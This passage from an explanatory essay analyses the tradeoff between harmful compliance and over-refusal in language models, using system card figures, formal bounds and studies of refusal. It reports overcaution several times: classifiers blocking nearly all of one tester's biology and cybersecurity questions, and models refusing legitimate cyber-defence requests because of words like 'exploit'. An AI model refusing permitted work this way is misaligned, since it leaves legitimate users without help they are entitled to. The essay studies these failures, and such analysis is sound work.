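The value of this tradeoff depends on what share of requests are harmful. When few are, a small rise in over-refusal can affect more people than a large fall in harmful compliance. If 1% of 100,000 sensitive requests were harmful and the test rates applied to all of them, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 337 unnecessary refusals. That may still be worthwhile, since helping someone make a weapon is much worse than refusing a harmless question.

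### Comparing generations

Anthropic retested the older models, so the rows in its table are comparable with each other. The figures don't match those in earlier cards because the company has updated the tests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances and reorganised two others by the time of that card. Mythos Preview had a harmless rate of 97.84% on the tests used then. Fable 5.1's rate is lower, at 94.67%, but later changes to the tests could explain some of the gap.

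Other results compare generations on a single test. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, reports how its small Haiku models handled 61 harmful coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, with ten attempts at each:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Permitted requests assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 98.9% |

Both failures became much less common on this test, so Haiku 4.5 was evidently far from the best possible tradeoff between them. The newer model is also more capable in general, so the improvement can't be credited to safety training alone.

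Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often. Anthropic's models therefore show both the older tradeoff and a clear gain on both measures in the same area of work.

OpenAI claims in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. OpenAI says it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats.

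OpenAI replaced its older safety tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The new tests use difficult conversations based on real ones, chosen from cases where existing models didn't give ideal responses. This may favour new models, because a model that makes as many mistakes as an older one, but different mistakes, will score better on a test built from the older model's mistakes. The company also warns against comparing the scores with those in most earlier cards, because its policies, graders and prompts have changed. A joint gain is therefore plausible for these three generations, but the claim can't be extended back to GPT-4 or o1.

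### Refusals from outside the model

All these figures describe the model on its own, sometimes with a system prompt. A released product may also have classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block some of them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set its classifiers to send queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. The company said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

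For some users the effect was much larger. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. The model also refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where the safeguards had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. In Anthropic's test without these safeguards, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests.

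The two kinds of test use different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the classifiers' effect exactly. But a developer can reduce over-refusal in the model and then reintroduce some of it through the safeguards around the model. Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but Anthropic still expected them to trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that this would block some harmless work.

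## Is part of the tradeoff impossible to train away?

Part of the tradeoff probably can't be trained away, because people with different purposes can send the same words, and a model that receives only those words has to treat those people alike. How much this reduces helpfulness depends on which answers the model can give and what else it knows about the person asking. Current models also make many mistakes that aren't due to this limit.

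### The same words from different people

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, paired the same questions with harmless and malicious motives. For example, a user asked how to start a fire without matches, either to prepare for a camping trip or to be able to burn the evidence of a planned crime.

Deciding whom to answer is a classification problem. Let $p_L(x)$ be the share of legitimate askers who send message $x$, $p_H(x)$ the share of harmful askers who send it, and $a(x)$ the probability that the model answers it. The two error rates are

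$$\text{false refusals} = \sum_x (1-a(x))\,p_L(x), \qquad \text{harmful compliance} = \sum_x a(x)\,p_H(x)$$

For any level of harmful compliance, the best policy ranks messages by $p_L(x)/p_H(x)$ and answers those with the highest ratios first. Moving the cut-off up or down traces a curve of false refusals against harmful compliance. The ideal corner, where both rates are zero, is usually out of reach because their sum can't be lower than

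$$\sum_x \min\big(p_L(x),\, p_H(x)\big)$$

The false refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate can't add up to less than the overlap between the messages that legitimate and harmful askers send. The overlap is zero only if no message ever comes from both groups. If 90% of harmful askers use words that no legitimate asker would use, the overlap is at most 10%. If everyone sends the same message, the overlap is 100%, so each percentage point off false refusals adds a point to harmful compliance. Training can bring a model closer to this limit by helping it notice more clues in a message, but it can never take the model past it.

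### What a partial answer changes

Suppose 1,000 people send the same message, and 20 of them intend harm. The figures for partial answers and proof of identity are invented:

| Policy | Legitimate askers helped | Harmful askers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer to a random 10% | 98 | 2 |
| Partial answer to everyone | 700 | 2 |
| Full answer with proof of identity, partial answer otherwise | 840 | 2 |
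| Full answer to everyone | 980 | 20 |

The partial answer helps seven times as many legitimate askers as the random policy, with no more harm. The model still can't tell legitimate askers from malicious ones, but the two groups need different things from the answer. A worried parent needs to know which household chemicals to keep apart, while a poisoner needs quantities and a method. The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe uses this difference. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) also notes that identical text can't reveal intent, but that a limited explanation may still be safe and useful.

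Allowing a partial answer also makes the developer's decision less sensitive to how heavily harm is weighted. If the only options are a full answer and a refusal, the developer should refuse everyone once one harmful use counts as worse than 49 legitimate askers going unhelped. If a partial answer is also an option, it is the best choice whenever one harmful use counts as much as about 16 to 350 unhelped askers.

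Some requests have no good partial answer. A security tester may need the same working code as an attacker, and Uppaal and colleagues found that models' high-level answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging such requests by five factors, none of which requires guessing a particular user's intentions. They include the risk of an attack, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to ask.

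### Evidence of who is asking

The table's fourth policy assumes that half of the legitimate askers can prove they work in a relevant field and that none of the harmful ones can. If one harmful asker also obtained proof, the policy would help about 3 harmful askers instead of 2. It would still help 840 legitimate askers, while a model without proof of identity could help only about 714 if it helped the same number of harmful askers.

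Evidence about who is asking has to be harder for harmful users to produce than for legitimate ones. Anyone can type "I'm a nurse", so if a model trusts such claims, harmful users will soon make them too. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checks outside the conversation. A developer would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and refuse to provide it by default. Users could unlock moderate-risk categories with an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and high-risk categories with a credential such as a biosafety certificate.

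Wybitul argues that this would be a strict improvement if developers required proof only for requests they would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users would gain, but the effect on safety depends on how good the checks are, since someone with harmful intent who passes one gets an answer the model would previously have refused to give.

Requiring credentials for knowledge that is now freely available would make some legitimate users worse off. Wybitul estimates that requiring them for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The proposal is untested. It would link people's names to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries without suitable certificates. Checking users' credentials would also not reveal what they intend to do.

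### When people disagree about harm

Even a model that knew everyone's purpose would need a standard of harm, and people disagree about which one to use. In the Safe RLHF project, workers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgements. If a share $p$ of workers takes the majority view on a choice between two options, two random workers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 66.5% when $p$ is about 0.79. A model that gives everyone the same verdict therefore can't match more than about 79% of individual judgements, and the limit is lower if some choices are more contested than others.

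Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and developers can reduce its effect by averaging over more raters. But people can also disagree after careful thought. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* reports a user study of seven requests whose intent was unclear. The last column is the remainder after the first two, presumably people inclined to answer.

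| Topic of the request | Inclined to refuse | Neutral or not sure | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaslighting | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Fraud | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| Identity theft | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Theft | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| Cyberattack | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| Bomb making | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Pornography | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

If a model answers the cyberattack request, about 35% of these people would have preferred a refusal. If it refuses, about 23% would probably call that over-refusal. The study can't show whether a partial answer would satisfy both groups. It also can't show how common such disagreement is, because the researchers chose requests that were hard to judge. Many of the unsure participants may have wanted to know why the person was asking, in which case the problem is missing information rather than a difference in values.

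Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object that Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit. They also argue that no single set of values is both detailed enough to train on and acceptable to everyone. Paid raters may also choose what they think a largely American or Western employer wants. A refusal can also do harm, for example when a model won't tell a story about a trans person and so implies that the topic is suspect.

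Their last point matters most for the tradeoff, because it means a model can't reach perfect harmlessness by refusing everything. The vague instructions are easier to fix. A developer can write a detailed policy and train raters to apply it, as OpenAI has done, and the raters should then agree more often. But users who disagree with the policy will still find some answers harmful and some refusals unnecessary. *Position* (2025) argues that RLHF can't fully represent diverse values while being practical and robust, and that current practice sacrifices some diversity.

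### Why a limit on harm can't raise the ceiling

Let $H(\pi)$ be the helpfulness of a policy $\pi$, and $b$ the most harm that a developer will accept. The best achievable helpfulness is

$$H^*(b) = \max_\pi \{\, H(\pi) : \text{harm}(\pi) \le b \,\}$$

Lowering $b$ can only rule out policies, so $H^*$ can't rise. It stays the same if one of the most helpful policies meets the new limit, and otherwise it falls. This holds for any task, model and pair of scores.

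But we can't tell from the argument how large the loss is. In the example of 1,000 askers, a developer who will let the model help at most 2 harmful askers loses 90% of the possible helpfulness if the model gives full answers at random, 29% if it gives the partial answer, and 14% if it requires proof of identity. If messages like this made up 1% of all requests, the loss with partial answers would be about 0.3% across all requests. The real loss would be difficult to measure because developers rarely learn what a user intended.

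The argument also applies only to the best achievable policy. Trained models usually fall short of that, which is how Huang and colleagues could get a slightly more helpful model by training on combined prompts than by training for helpfulness alone.

### Formal limits and their assumptions

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) give the proof closest to the information problem. They define harm as leakage, or how much a model's answers raise a malicious user's confidence in the correct answer to a dangerous question. Users can piece that answer together from several harmless-looking replies, so the researchers limit the expected leakage over a whole series of questions.

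One way to stay within a limit $\epsilon$ is to give the model's normal answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{L_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

and an empty reply otherwise, where $L_{\max}$ is the most that one exchange could leak in expectation. Legitimate users then get a fraction $t$ of the usual benefit. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $L_{\max}$, this is the random 10% policy from the example. A second theorem covers every method of meeting the limit. It shows that a model can teach a legitimate user little if that person wants exactly the dangerous knowledge, but may teach much more if the two needs differ.

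These results also apply to trained models, but only to those that guarantee the limit for the worst possible question and asker. OpenAI's policy, for example, sets a looser standard, which is whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. The theorems show that a strict guarantee would significantly reduce helpfulness, but not how much helpfulness is lost under a looser standard.

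In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations. They measured helpfulness as the probability of correctly answering an unrelated question, such as one about international law. At low strengths $r$, alignment improves roughly in proportion to $r$ and helpfulness falls roughly in proportion to $r^2$, so halving the strength roughly halves the gain but cuts the loss to about a quarter. In tests on versions of Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's behaviour on harmful or racist prompts, with only a moderate loss of accuracy.

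The proof assumes that the vector separates good responses from bad ones and acts like random noise on unrelated questions. The predicted loss comes from this noise, and Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce such noise. Even for steering, their formula only sets an upper bound on helpfulness. With the values they report, this bound doesn't fall below the model's original score until the steering strength reaches at least about 2. The formula therefore doesn't prove any loss at lower strengths, although their measurements show smaller losses there.

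**Geometry.** Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in a model's internal representations, and that training can move those representations only a limited distance $B$. The tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of ability directions. The largest safety gain that leaves every ability unchanged is then

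$$\Delta_S = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

A model can still achieve 95% of the maximum gain at a tax rate $\tau$ of 0.1, and 71% at a rate of 0.5. Young divides $\tau$ into a permanent part, set by the task, and a part that exists only because the model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. The second part is about $m/d$ for $m$ unrelated abilities and $d$ dimensions, so 100 abilities would add about 0.024 to $\tau$ in a model with 4,096 dimensions and about 0.012 in one with 8,192.

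Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may always overlap, because both depend on understanding the reader. But a model can have a skill and use it only in some cases. The overlap forces a tradeoff only if the model can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, or a chemistry student from a poisoner, which is again the information limit.

The tax rate can also mislead because squaring removes the sign, so it is as high when improving safety also improves ability as when the two conflict. Liang and colleagues found a moderate positive similarity between their helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, which they think helps explain why the tradeoff in their models was small. Young's analysis covers only average behaviour and small changes to a model, and its predictions about model size are untested.

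One of Young's theorems shows that keeping an ability fixed can reduce the conflict between two aims, which seems to contradict the argument about constraints. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are at right angles, and better reasoning helps the first exactly as much as it hurts the second. Without a constraint, a step of length 1 can improve both aims by 0.71, or one by 1 and the other by 0. If reasoning has to stay fixed, any step that improves one aim improves the other equally, by at most 0.71. The constraint removes the conflict only by ruling out the unbalanced steps. The best balanced step was already available without it, although a constraint might help an imperfect training method find that step.

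*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) shows that if training weakens a bad behaviour without removing it, some prompts can still bring it out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that separate filters on a model's inputs or outputs face serious computational barriers. These narrower results make a guarantee of zero harm unlikely, but neither establishes how much helpfulness must be lost for a given reduction in harm.

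*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a minimum error that more data can't remove when feedback carries too little information. For example, identifying one of 1,024 possible standards takes 10 bits, so feedback that conveys only 4 bits can't do it reliably. The paper suggests this limit may help explain the alignment tax, but one of its main assumptions needs to be checked for each task.

### How far away are current models?

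Claude Haiku 4.5 can't have been at the limit, since Haiku 5.5 made fewer errors of both kinds on the same test. Research on training methods also suggests there is room to improve.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated how much reward a model can gain for a given amount of drift from its starting point. If $\pi^*$ is the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the gain in average reward over the starting model is

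$$\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big]$$

For example, if a model gives a safe answer (reward 1) half the time and an unsafe answer (reward 0) the other half, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ is safe 88% of the time. The researchers also found a way to estimate the limit from the starting model's responses, before any training.

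They tested this on safety prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at every level of drift tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N, which writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit but takes far more computation per answer. Drift is a rough proxy for lost helpfulness, because a model can change a lot and remain just as useful. The result still shows that standard training can fall well short of what is possible, at least in a model of this size.

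Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, project each safety update so that it avoids directions that matter for general abilities. They prove that this can improve safety while preserving those abilities, and they report no loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following. Young, however, describes the method's losses as generally small except in mathematics and coding. Either way, the method addresses damage to general ability and can't help when different people send identical messages.

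Some refusals also seem to depend on wording more than on meaning. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an approved cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The three models refused 12.2% of requests overall, from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one focused on safety. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such words.

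The models refused these prompts even when users said they had authorization. That may be reasonable, since an attacker could say the same. Refusals triggered by single words are harder to justify, because defenders need those words too. But the two rates imply that only about one in eight refusals involved such words, so most must have had other causes. The study also included no attackers, so it can't show how much harm the refusals would have prevented. To find out how close these models are to the limit, researchers would need to test them on requests from both attackers and defenders and estimate how much their requests overlap.
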